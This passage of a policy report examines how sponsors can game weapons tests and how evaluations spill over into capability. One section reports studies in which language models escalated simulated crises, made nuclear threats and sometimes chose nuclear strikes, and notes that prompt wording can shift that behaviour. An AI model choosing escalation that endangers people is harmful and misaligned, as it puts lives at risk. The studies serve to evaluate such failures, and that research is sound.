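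The test is the same, but different companies now apply. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every good one. With the larger prize, all 21 companies run trials. On average, one useless drug (5% of 20) and 0.8 good drugs pass, so useless drugs make up 1 ÷ 1.8, or 56%, of approvals.

Suppose a trial costs the maker C, approval is worth R to it, and the false-pass rate is *a*. The maker of a useless product can expect *a* × R − C from a trial, which is a loss only if *a* is below C ÷ R. For a $10 million trial and a $100 million reward, the limit is 10%, so a test with a 5% false-pass rate is strict enough. With a $1 billion reward, the limit falls to 1%. Bates and colleagues point out that a false-pass rate of 0.5% would again deter the makers of useless drugs. The idea goes back to the economist Aleksey Tetenov. According to *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021), he found that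 a regulator who wants the best result in the worst case must make sure that no useless product is worth testing.

For a weapon, R is the value of the order. The Pentagon's drone contests, which award orders as prizes, fit the model fairly well. If the orders grow and the contest stays the same, it may begin to attract companies that are unlikely to make a good drone but have a fair chance of doing well in the contest by luck.

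For most large weapons, however, the government pays for the tests, so the rule gives much less protection. C is the sponsor's own cost, and if that cost falls to zero, so does the limit on the false-pass rate, which no real test can meet. The table shows this for the maker of a useless product, assuming a $10 million trial, a 5% false-pass rate and a $100 million reward.

| Who pays for the trial | What the maker can expect |
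|---|---|
| The maker pays everything | Loses $5 million |
| The government pays 90% in advance | Gains $4 million |
| The government pays everything in advance | Gains $5 million |
| The government repays 90%, but only after approval | Loses $4.55 million |

The last row adapts a proposal from *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026). The paper addresses the opposite problem, that expensive trials deter makers of promising but uncertain products. Under its proposal, the regulator refunds part of the cost if the product is approved. In simulations using data on antibiotics, this raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard trials. With such a refund, the maker of a useless weapon still risks bearing almost the whole cost, unlike with an advance payment. But the refund also makes passing more valuable,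 which gives a sponsor who can influence how the trial is run more reason to do so.

The model fits a programme office inside the armed forces less well. The office spends public money on tests and does not collect $100 million if the weapon passes, but it stands to lose its budget, and perhaps be closed, if the weapon fails. It may well avoid a hard test altogether, an option Bates and colleagues do not give their drug company once it has decided to apply.

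The companies in the model also know for certain whether their product works, which real sponsors seldom do. In the $100 million example, the 5% test keeps out makers who are sure their product is useless, but a maker who thinks its product has a one in fifteen chance of working would break even by applying. If all applicants were like this one, about 47% of approved products would be useless.

In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), the same researchers therefore suggest a stricter limit, about a quarter of C ÷ R. A maker who cares only about average profit applies only if it thinks its chance of approval is at least C ÷ R. The chance that its product is useless and passes by luck is at most *a*. So useless products make up at most *a* ÷ (C ÷ R) of approvals, or 25% if *a* is a quarter of C ÷ R. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive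 Agents* (2024), Shi, Bates and Wainwright tightened this bound and extended it to companies that dislike risk, which are easier to deter. A start-up that will close without a contract may be harder to deter, since it has little to lose by gambling.

Sponsors can also choose how large a trial to run. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) shows that a maker whose product is worse than the existing one will always pick the smallest trial allowed, because it costs the least and gives the product the best chance of passing by luck. An evaluator should therefore use statistics to set a minimum number of runs. The paper also shows that makers of inferior products already stay away once the false-pass rate is down to a critical level. Making the test stricter than that keeps out no more of them, but it discourages makers of good products with small markets. A firm with an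 excellent mine-clearing robot and perhaps 40 possible sales could easily be one of these.

In trials that continue over months, a sponsor can also choose to stop when the results look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, describe payments that still deter makers of useless products. The evaluator keeps a running score of the evidence, calculated so that a useless product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, no matter when the sponsor stops. If entry costs $10 million, the buyer could promise $100 million at a score of 20 and a further $500 million at 100. Each promise is worth an average of at most $5 million to the maker of a useless product, so on average the maker can do no better than recover its entry cost. An army could use such a schedule to buy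 drones in growing batches, but the company would have to pay the entry cost itself. Otherwise the schedule would no longer deter makers of useless products, for the same reason as before.

### Persuasion without lying

So far this section has assumed that the regulator chooses the test. In many weapons programmes the sponsor chooses it, or at least proposes the scenarios. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much someone can gain just by choosing the test, assuming that they must report the full result honestly and that the audience knows exactly how the test works.

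Their example is a prosecutor and a judge, but it works equally well with a sponsor and an approving official. Both believe there is a 30% chance that a new weapon is safe. The official will approve it only if the chance is at least 50%, so without further evidence the official will refuse. A perfect test would reveal whether the weapon is safe, so the official would approve it 30% of the time.

The sponsor can win approval more often with a less accurate test. Suppose that safe weapons always pass and unsafe weapons pass three times in seven. Out of 100 such weapons, 30 are safe and all of them pass, but so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 weapons that pass are safe, so the official thinks a weapon that passes has exactly a 50% chance of being safe, and approves it. The sponsor wins approval 60% of the time, although everyone knows that only 30% of the weapons are safe and nobody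 has lied.

A test like this is not hard to build. If a safe drone never attacks an ambulance and an unsafe one does so in a quarter of runs at dusk, an unsafe drone will get through three dusk runs without a mistake about 42% of the time, close to three in seven. The sponsor can propose a programme of 100 runs with three at dusk, and the official can read all of it. With only two dusk runs, a pass would leave the official 43% confident that the drone is safe, and the official would say no. With 20, hardly any unsafe drone would pass, so the sponsor does best by proposing just enough dusk runs for a pass to win approval.

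When the starting belief is below the confidence the official requires, the sponsor's highest possible approval rate is the starting belief divided by the required confidence, which here is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. If the official insisted on being 90% sure, the rate would fall to 33%, barely more than the 30% a perfect test would give. If pressure to avoid delay led the official to settle for 40%, the rate would rise to 75%. The Pentagon's rule that officials must record a refusal as a "risk of inaction" presumably lowers the confidence they require, and so makes designing a weak test more rewarding for a sponsor.

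The sponsor has to know what the official believes at the outset. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who lacks such knowledge. In the example, if the official actually gave the weapon a 20% chance of being safe, a pass on the same test would raise this only to 37%, and the sponsor would never get approval. An evaluator might therefore keep some doubts private until the sponsor has committed to a test plan, though this is in tension with the advice to publish criteria early.

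Honest reporting matters as well. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a case where the interested party may have dictated the report and the audience can't tell whether it has. With the same numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that the sponsor has dictated a pass. The official will discount every pass, so the sponsor has to compensate with a stricter test, which only two in seven unsafe weapons pass. The overall approval rate stays at 60%. But once the chance of a dictated report exceeds three in seven, a pass will not convince the official, however good the test. An honest sponsor in a branch of the armed forces with a bad reputation therefore has a selfish reason to want someone else to control the report. These results assume the official is as suspicious as the facts warrant, and one who is too trusting will approve unsafe weapons.

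### The Sergeant York gun

Ford Aerospace developed the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, for the U.S. Army in the early 1980s. Its radar and computer found aircraft, ranked them and aimed the two barrels; the crew decided whether to fire.

In 1982 American and British officers came to see a prototype, and the journalist Gregg Easterbrook reported that its guns swung towards the reviewing stand. A Ford manager blamed water that had got into the electronics when someone washed the vehicle for the occasion. Later trials went better, but critics in Congress, including the Oregon Republican Denny Smith, thought the Army had made them too easy and cited the radar reflectors on the target drones. The Army replied that a small drone needs a reflector to look like a full-sized aircraft on radar. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the reflectors should have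 been.

In 1985 soldiers operated the gun in more realistic trials, some against pilots who flew as an enemy might. The Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress had created two years earlier, concluded that the gun had not protected the troops adequately and had broken down too often, although it improved on the gun it was meant to replace. That August Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme, on which the department had spent about $1.8 billion. How much the trials contributed to the cancellation is still open to argument. Soviet helicopters had acquired missiles that outranged the gun, and its supporters believed that engineers could repair the remaining faults.

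The Army paid for most of the development, so the threat of losing its own money did little to restrain Ford. The reflectors are closer to the persuasion model, because everyone could learn that they were there and people still disagreed about how much a hit proved. The gun finally went through a test that its sponsors did not fully control, and the secretary had put off further purchases until he had the results.

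### The 1984 missile intercept

In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army tried to destroy a dummy warhead in space by hitting it with an interceptor that carried no explosive. The first three attempts failed, but the fourth succeeded in June 1984, and supporters of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative could cite it for years.

In 1993 The New York Times reported that former officials and scientists had described a programme of deception. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, scientists on the project alleged that the fourth test was rigged to get hundreds of millions of dollars from Congress. A military officer said the programme was never meant to deceive Congress but that someone had used it improperly.

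Congress asked for an investigation, and GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed part of the story. The Army had planned to fake a success in the first two tests, both in 1983, to mislead the Soviet Union and influence arms-control talks. It had arranged for an explosive charge to destroy the target if the interceptor passed close by, so that Soviet sensors would record a hit, but both interceptors missed by too much for the plan to work. For the fourth test, GAO examined whether the two objects had really collided and whether the interceptor had an undisclosed guidance system. Its investigators concluded from the records that the deception plan had not affected the result, and they found no evidence that the department had deceived Congress about the technology. Their conclusion about the fourth test conflicts with the testimony of unnamed participants that supports the allegation.

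Even a real hit needs interpretation. The Army had heated the target before launch and turned it side-on to the interceptor, which made it much easier for an infrared sensor to detect. That choice is defensible in a test of whether such a collision is possible at all. But the hit provides little evidence about whether the interceptor could strike an enemy's warhead, which would be cold, might not be side-on, and could be travelling among decoys.

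Kamenica and Gentzkow's model rests on the assumption that the result cannot be falsified, but the Army was prepared to falsify it in the first two tests. The false pass was meant to deceive Moscow, but an American official without access to the secret would have seen the same explosion. This problem is peculiar to military testing, because an armed force, unlike a drug company, may have a legitimate reason to deceive others about a trial, and its own legislature can be deceived too.

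### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command held a war game to test new ideas for fighting quickly with superior information. The game combined simulation with real troops, involved about 13,500 people and cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy force, which represented a country in the Persian Gulf. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said beforehand that the enemy force would play freely and could win.

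Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, and attacked first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation he sank at least sixteen ships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers then refloated the fleet. According to Van Riper, they later told him to leave his air-defence radars where American forces could destroy them, and forbade him to shoot at the aircraft bringing in paratroopers. He gave up directing his force before the game ended, and the Americans won.

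The restart had a practical justification, because real troops had gathered for a limited time and had landings to rehearse. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that an officer who is killed on the first day can either sit idle for the next 13 days or come back to life and learn something. Defenders of the restart also questioned the sinking of the ships, because the simulation had put them unrealistically close to shore and had handled their defences badly. Van Riper objected mainly to what came after the restart, and feared that soldiers would go to war with ideas that no experiment had properly supported.

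The command's own report, which became public years later, settles part of the dispute. According to the report, the controllers constrained the enemy's free play until "the end state was scripted", which ensured an American victory. It is still uncertain whether a real fleet would have been so vulnerable. The experiment cost $250 million, but its most interesting result went largely unexamined because nobody reran the opening attack with the ships further out and the simulation's faults corrected.

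Neither model covers this case well, because in both, the rules stay fixed once the test has begun. Joint Forces Command could see an unwelcome result and then change the test. This is more powerful than choosing a lenient test in advance, because the sponsor does not need to guess how lenient the test has to be.

### Making success harder to stage

Evaluators can remove that option by fixing the criteria before the first run. For the drone, they might require that it attack no ambulance in 60 runs at dusk, and define in advance what counts as an attack. They should also set a decision rule that specifies what will follow from each possible result. This rule is easy to neglect, but it directly affects how fast a weapon reaches the field. If evaluators specify only what the drone must do to pass, the sponsor will treat a pass as a promise to buy. Under a rule that a pass permits the purchase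 of only 50 drones for further trials, the sponsor would need new evidence to request 5,000.

Fixed criteria can't cover every problem, because nobody can foresee everything. A drone might satisfy all of them and still circle back over its own operators. Officials should therefore remain free to refuse a weapon that has passed, if they give a reason in writing. Letting them approve a weapon that has failed would encourage its sponsor to pressure them. This asymmetry will delay or block some good weapons. People who think American procurement is already too slow will consider this a serious drawback, and they may be right about a jammer that a base needs next month.

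A developer who knows the test scenes can prepare for them without meaning to cheat, by fixing whatever goes wrong in rehearsal until nothing does. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping the scenes secret until the run. Secrecy also removes the sponsor's main advantage in the persuasion model, the choice of conditions. But each secret scene can be used only once, because the engineers need the recordings afterwards to repair the drone, and new scenes take staff and range time. Companies also complain, sometimes with reason, that a secret scene fell outside the conditions the army had asked for. Evaluators can mostly answer this complaint by publishing the list of possible conditions (dusk, smoke, jamming, civilian vehicles) and keeping only the combinations secret.

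Secret scenes are still limited to what the evaluator can imagine. An opponent who wants to win and is free to choose tactics will try things no evaluator had thought of, as Van Riper did with his couriers. Such an opponent can also win by exploiting a fault in the simulator, so someone has to check whether the trick would work at sea. Results are hard to compare when drones face opponents of different skill, because the scores reflect the opponents as much as the drones. An early defeat can also leave thousands of soldiers waiting around at the organizer's expense, but much of that expense is avoidable. Joint Forces Command could have let the enemy play freely in several simulations, at a small fraction of the price, and then held its landings as a drill that it openly called scripted.

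None of this helps if the sponsor can choose which runs to report. A useless weapon with a 5% chance of passing one trial has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Bates and colleagues give a similar example from drug regulation, in which a placebo passes about 0.06% of the time if the company must succeed in both of two trials, but 4.9% of the time if one success is enough. The remedy is to number every run before it starts and account for every number afterwards.

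Sponsors will rightly reply that some runs don't count, for example because a tow cable snapped or a target caught fire. Evaluators should let a run be struck out if someone who has not yet seen the result makes that decision. Complete reports also take time to read, and they give an adversary who obtains them a list of weaknesses. And a list of runs doesn't guarantee a candid account of each one. In June 1997 Boeing and its subcontractor TRW flew a missile-defence sensor past a set of targets. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), they reported that the test had achieved its primary objectives but that they had detected some sensor abnormalities. It took years to establish how serious the abnormalities were, and GAO had to compile a table of which results and limitations the contractors had put in writing, and when.

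Reporting rules work against the interests of everyone on the project unless someone gains by finding a fault. An army could promote test officers for the faults they discover, or pay a team for each verified failure that the developer had missed. Testers could abuse this by reporting many trivial faults, so payments would have to depend on how much harm each fault could do.

Credit for failures should go to the people who look for them, not to the company selling the weapon. Suppose the buyer tried to encourage candour by giving the company $8 million for every well-documented failure. In the earlier example, the maker of a useless weapon pays $10 million for the trial and expects $5 million from the chance of a lucky pass. The 95% chance of failing would now add an expected $7.6 million. The maker would come out $2.6 million ahead on average, so it would again be profitable to test useless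 weapons.

The easiest measure is to label demonstrations as demonstrations. A useful label would list the number of rehearsals and their results, who placed the targets, what information the weapon had beforehand, and what a person stood ready to do. The organisers of the Swedish drone flight at least called it a "demo", whereas the Army called its intercept an experiment and the Bush administration called its silos in Alaska a test bed. Honest labels reduce a sponsor's publicity somewhat, and they do not improve the evidence. They also tend to get lost. A video of a drone hitting a vehicle will circulate without its caption, so the information about rehearsals and targets should appear in the video itself.

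## Choosing what to test without advancing the weapon

An army could follow all of this advice and still make its drone more capable. To find out whether the drone attacks ambulances at dusk, testers have to build dusk scenes, label the ambulances, choose a scoring method and explain the drone's mistakes. Engineers need the same scenes, labels, scoring method and explanations to improve the drone. Capability spillover is the improvement in a weapon, or in the ability to build one, that comes from work meant only to assess it.

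Labelled images are probably the easiest of these by-products to reuse. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A navy could use the same images to check how easily a drone would recognise its ships, but they would be just as useful to an attacker afterwards. Gupta and Reddie also point out that Ukrainian forces run recognition models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. When the models are small and the hardware is cheap, getting good images accounts for more of the difficulty of building the weapon.

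### Four choices that affect spillover

An evaluator can test how a weapon fails or how well it can perform. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) placed almost 200 camera views in a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine and asked commercial AI models to mark targets. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. The study did not measure targeting accuracy, so a weapons maker can learn from it that these models are dangerous to rely on, but not which would aim best.

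Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run performance tests. One measured how well models link a person's accounts on different platforms and sort people into targets, associates and bystanders. The posts were simulated, so the test produced no files on real people, but its scores still rank models by their usefulness for targeting. According to Vals AI, Anthropic also showed that models can write guidance software for simulated attack drones, which means the test's output is itself weapon software. Such tests are worth running because a government can hardly decide whether to restrict a capability without knowing whether it exists. But they will usually have more spillover than a search for failures.

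The choice of test article also affects how much a test advances the weapon. Commissioning a prototype to study the risks of drone swarms requires someone to build a swarm, which may be most of the work of making the weapon. Testing a system already in service adds no new hardware, and its faults are the most urgent to find because soldiers are using it now. An unarmed stand-in, such as a commercial drone carrying the same camera as the weapon, leaves out the warhead and the fuse. A simulation needs no hardware, but it isn't automatically the safest choice. If a simulator is realistic enough to expose the software's mistakes at dusk, engineers can probably use it to train the software to avoid them.

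Evaluators also decide how much information from the test to give the developer. They can send only a pass or fail result, a description of the conditions in which the software failed, or every recording. Even a bare score can help with tuning, since a company can submit ten versions and keep the best. Evaluators can reduce this by limiting the number of submissions. But if they send too little information, the company can't repair the fault or show that the evaluators made a mistake.

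The last choice is who keeps the scenes, labels and simulator. If a weapons company builds them under contract, its staff will still know how to build them after deleting the files. If the evaluator keeps them and runs the tests on its own machines, the company learns less, but outsiders cannot check the evaluator's work. Publishing everything lets outsiders check it but also gives every other weapons maker the same tools.

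### Target recognition in a drone

Suppose an army already uses a drone whose software must tell an armoured engineering vehicle from an ambulance. An evaluator freezes the software and tests it on 40 simulated scenes containing ambulances, five in each of eight conditions. The software marks an ambulance as a target twice at dusk and once in smoke. The evaluator then runs 160 more scenes in those two conditions, varying the light, the density of the smoke and the angle of the ambulance. At dusk the software marks the ambulance in 24 of 80 scenes, nearly always when the ambulance is side-on. In smoke it does so in only one of 80. The evaluator advises the army not to use the drone after sunset where there may be ambulances.

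With 200 scenes, the army learned something it could act on the same day, but it didn't learn the weapon's failure rate. The 24 mistakes in 80 scenes come from a deliberate search for failures, and soldiers will meet a different mix of light and angles. To estimate how many people the drone will kill by mistake, an official needs many more scenes, with light and angles in roughly the proportions that soldiers will encounter.

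A team that wants to raise performance would set up the work differently at almost every point.

| Choice | Finding failures | Raising performance |
|---|---|---|
| Question | When does the software mark an ambulance? | How many armoured vehicles does it find, and how could it find more? |
| Test article | The version in service, frozen | Several new versions |
| Scenes | 200, mostly close to the first mistakes | 20,000, across all conditions |
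| What the company receives | The conditions and the number of mistakes | Every image and label, after each round |
| Who keeps the data | The evaluator | The company and the army |

The separation is less clean than the table suggests. Even if the evaluator tells the company only that the mistakes occur "at dusk, side-on", its engineers can generate thousands of such scenes. Suppose they retrain the software and the share of dusk scenes with a mistake falls from 30% to 5%. The features that distinguish an ambulance from an engineering vehicle also help the software find engineering vehicles, so it now finds more of those at dusk too. The army lifts its restriction and can use the drone for several more hours a day. Reporting the fault has improved the weapon, although nobody intended that, and no choice of question or test article could have prevented it.

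The evaluator can have some influence over what happens next by recommending a restriction and reporting the details to the official who controls the drone's use before reporting them to the company. A restriction, such as a ban on use after sunset, prevents mistakes without the gain in capability that retraining brings. Vals AI favours a remedy of this kind and wants AI companies to add safeguards against such uses, which would not make the models better at choosing targets. But commanders lose some use of the drone under a restriction and will press for retraining instead.

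Withholding the fault altogether is hard to defend when the drone is in service, because people may die from a mistake the evaluator knew about. It is easier to defend for a prototype that the army would otherwise cancel, because repairing it may put it into service. The evaluator rarely knows which situation applies. Someone who wants the drone fielded will also object to the word "spillover". The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, and they would argue that the purpose of the test is to produce software that does this better, so deliberately leaving it worse would be perverse. The objection is strong if soldiers will use the weapon anyway, but weaker if the repair mainly leads them to use it more.

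### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, made several of these choices in advance when it set up a programme to measure the ethics of autonomous weapons. In *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), it asked for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring them, to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme would not pay for new algorithms, so contractors had to try their benchmarks on existing ones, which also had to be open to inspection by evaluators.

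DARPA planned two 12-month phases. In the first, contractors would break down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things a computer can record, and build a simulator to generate scenes. In the second, they would cut the benchmark down to its most useful inputs, and the government might collect real sensor data for comparison. DARPA required a benchmark to return the correct readiness level in 68% of trials at the end of the first phase and 95% at the end of the second.

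In December 2024 DARPA (2024) named seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab and the University of New South Wales. The New Republic reported a budget of $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025. A philosopher whose team DARPA had turned down told the magazine that paying Raytheon, now RTX, to work out the ethics of AI weapons was like a headline from The Onion. Peter Asaro, vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, was less surprised that arms makers might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, saying, "I mean, they do anyway." Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, thought it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

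If the two years began with that announcement, they are ending about now. DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme page has no final benchmark and no statement on whether the second phase went ahead.

However, one likely product of ASIMOV is public. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that scores "autonomy readiness levels", a term from ASIMOV's call for proposals. They credit DARPA's funding without naming the programme, but some of them work at Kitware and Duality, and *Duality AI Partners with Two Teams, CoVar and Kitware, on DARPA Program* (Military Embedded Systems, 2025) reports that both companies are part of ASIMOV.

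REBAR rates the difficulty of each condition of a simulated flight from 0 to 100 and uses the lowest rating for the whole flight. If a drone flies late in the day, in thickening fog (30) and light rain (20), the flight is rated 20. This rule is cautious because a drone gets no credit for hard conditions if any other condition was easy. But the conditions in this example (daylight, rain, fog and altitude) determine how hard it is to see a vehicle. They make the flight ethically difficult only in that poor visibility makes a wrongful attack more likely.

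The scoring also lets a drone get a higher score by failing a check. In the paper's worked example, a drone passes three checks of difficulty 30, 50 and 80, and its score is the lowest of them, 30, with a confidence of 100%. In the next run it fails the easiest check. Because the score covers only the checks the drone passed, the score rises to 50, while the confidence falls to about 66%. The two numbers are informative together, but a sponsor who quoted only the score would make the worse run look better.

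In their main experiment, Diller and colleagues tested a simple program for a simulated quadcopter that searches for objects such as a mobile radar. They ran it in 215 scene configurations, varying the number of civilians and how close they stood. The program was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. Yet it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy scenes, and they conclude that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present. Measuring recognition alone would not have revealed this problem, because the program recognised the bystanders but ignored them when marking targets.

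The spillover from this experiment was probably small, since nobody was about to deploy the program. The tools could do more to advance weapons. REBAR can generate tens of thousands of variations on a scene and show whether a mistake came from the drone's vision or its reasoning, and an engineer improving a weapon would want both capabilities. DARPA intends ASIMOV's tools to be open to the world, which would help independent evaluators check a company's claims but also help other companies build better weapons. Its call for proposals also describes quantitative standards as critical to "wider acceptance of autonomy in both defense and civil applications", so DARPA expected from the start that the benchmarks would encourage adoption.

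### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would make a military crisis worse. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing each turn from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The five models they tried, all now obsolete, included GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched a nuclear attack. A version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most dangerous.

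*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) repeats the exercise with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis, choosing actions on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full nuclear war. Every model made nuclear threats. They were often willing to use tactical weapons too, though less often than they threatened to, and full nuclear war was rare. None made even a symbolic concession when it was losing. GPT-5.2 twice reached 1,000 after choosing 725 and 950, because the simulation's random escalation pushed events further than the model had chosen. Counting only the endings would therefore overstate how often GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war.

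A larger study, *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses single decisions instead of long crises. It gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios based on simple games from game theory, and the models missed the choice that was best for everyone together in 39% of cases. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits. Across 490 scenarios of this type, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference that an average for "AI models" would almost entirely hide. One weakness is that another AI model wrote and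 checked the scenarios, although two people who classified a sample of 30 agreed on 26.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), from August, extends this line of work to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

Defenders of military AI object that nobody would use a model this way. Panter, in *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, argues that the studies used off-the-shelf models without changing their setup. In a counter-study, simple additions to the prompt, such as instructions to "be cautious" or "consider de-escalation", significantly reduced escalation. Panter gives no figures for the reduction but expects models built for the military to do better still.

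The objection is a good reason not to treat these results as forecasts. But if two words can make a model more cautious, other words could presumably make it less cautious, and an officer under attack may well type "be decisive". A buyer would want to know about that sensitivity. Comparing models with people also helps, because some escalation is normal in war games. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices, but could be more aggressive and were more easily swayed by changes in the scenario.

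The simulations contribute little directly to weapons, since researchers run them on commercial models to study how the models fail. But they also lead to fixes, such as Panter's additions to the prompt. Cobben and colleagues improved outcomes by up to 31% by changing the rules of the games, with mediation working best. A ministry that had hesitated to use language models because of the escalation studies could cite either result as a reason to go ahead.

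### Benchmarks meant to help adoption

Other researchers want permanent military benchmarks partly because these would make AI easier to buy. In CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan count 8,208 benchmarking studies of language models in 2025, only about 2% of them related to defence. They propose a Defense Benchmarking Suite built around "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without AI. The AI is judged by how much it improves their work, for example by saving time or reducing errors. They argue that without such evidence, programmes can't set priorities and companies can't prove that their products help.

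The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* would tie benchmarks to purchasing. Companies would have to take part in benchmarking before winning a contract, the Pentagon's AI office would keep the results in a central repository, and workshops would teach purchasing officials how to use them. The proposal also calls for testing the models with attacks before deployment and for further tests after purchase. It asks for an extra $10 million and presents benchmarking as a way of "accelerating reliable procurement".

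The crisis simulations and these proposals therefore differ on most of the four choices. The simulations test commercial models for failures and leave the decision about use to others. A standing benchmark measures how well products already for sale perform military tasks and shows companies what to improve. This spillover is intentional, but a performance test can also stop a bad purchase. When the 18th Airborne Corps compared Maven with human analysts, in a rudimentary uplift study, Maven scored worse, which gave officials a reason not to replace the analysts.

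Gupta and Reddie want benchmarks for the opposite purpose, to decide which AI capabilities the government should control. They would measure what a system can do, such as recognise targets with a degraded sensor, and tighten export rules when dangerous capabilities become easier to obtain. To keep the measurements current, hardware makers and owners of large datasets would have to give evaluators access, and the programme would encourage academics and trusted third parties to build state-of-the-art algorithms. The programme would then be creating some of the capability it was meant to monitor, including the best available targeting software. Gupta and Reddie would host companies' models in a secure computing centre with no outside connection, which limits who gets the files, but the researchers would still leave knowing how to build the algorithms. They acknowledge other risks, including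 that developers may optimise for the benchmarks.

### Nuclear safety tests

Arguments over whether a safety test is also weapons development are much older than AI. During a pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory worried that an accident could set off a nuclear explosion in some American warheads. They ran a series of experiments, starting with too little nuclear material to produce an explosion and adding more in small steps. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987), by Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt, reports that there were 35 experiments and that even the largest released less nuclear energy than a pound of ordinary explosive. By changing the amount of nuclear material, the scientists could study the accident without testing the weapon at full power.

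Safety became the main argument for full tests in the early 1990s. A panel of physicists led by Sidney Drell told Congress in 1990 that some warheads lacked modern safety features, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident. In 1992 Congress passed a law allowing up to 15 more tests before October 1996, mostly to add such features. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, had argued that the country needed few tests because it could retire the less safe warheads or rely on designs it had already tested. The laboratories were more reluctant than Kidder to give up testing.

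President Clinton never used the allowance. In July 1993 he accepted that more tests could somewhat improve safety and reliability, but judged that the risk of encouraging other countries to test outweighed these benefits. Officials then argued over whether a treaty should permit very small explosions. In August 1995, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found that tests with yields equivalent to a few pounds of TNT would add little to confidence in the existing weapons, and Clinton endorsed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature the following year.

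Kidder's argument applies fairly well to autonomous weapons. Before paying for a test to make a weapon safer, an army can ask whether withdrawing the weapon or using an older one would achieve the same safety. But the United States had data from about a thousand nuclear tests when it stopped, and no army has a comparable archive for autonomous weapons. The Los Alamos scientists could also separate a warhead's resistance to accidents from its power, whereas a drone relies on the same software to avoid an ambulance and to find an armoured vehicle. A ban on tests would also be harder to verify, because seismometers can detect all but the smallest nuclear explosions, but someone can test targeting software ten thousand times overnight in an ordinary office without anyone outside noticing.

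### A replica of a germ bomb

In September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret American projects to assess the threat from biological weapons. In Project Clear Vision, which began in 1997, the CIA had a contractor build and test copies of a Soviet bomblet to see how well it spread germs. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency bought commercial equipment and set up a small germ factory in Nevada, to learn whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed. The team produced harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax. The third, later known as Project Jefferson, was a plan to recreate a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, and test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

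All three projects were meant for defence, but their test articles were very different. Researchers on Bacchus got their answer with a harmless substitute. Clear Vision required the contractor to build much of a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows work with germs for protective purposes but bans weapons designed to deliver them for hostile purposes, and officials disagreed about whether the ban covered the bomblet. Its defenders pointed out that it had no fuse and that the purpose was defensive. Critics replied that the treaty makes no exception for building a delivery device to study it, and that other governments would not accept the same explanation from Iran or Russia. Jefferson was harder to judge, because a substitute might not have shown whether the vaccine worked against the real strain.

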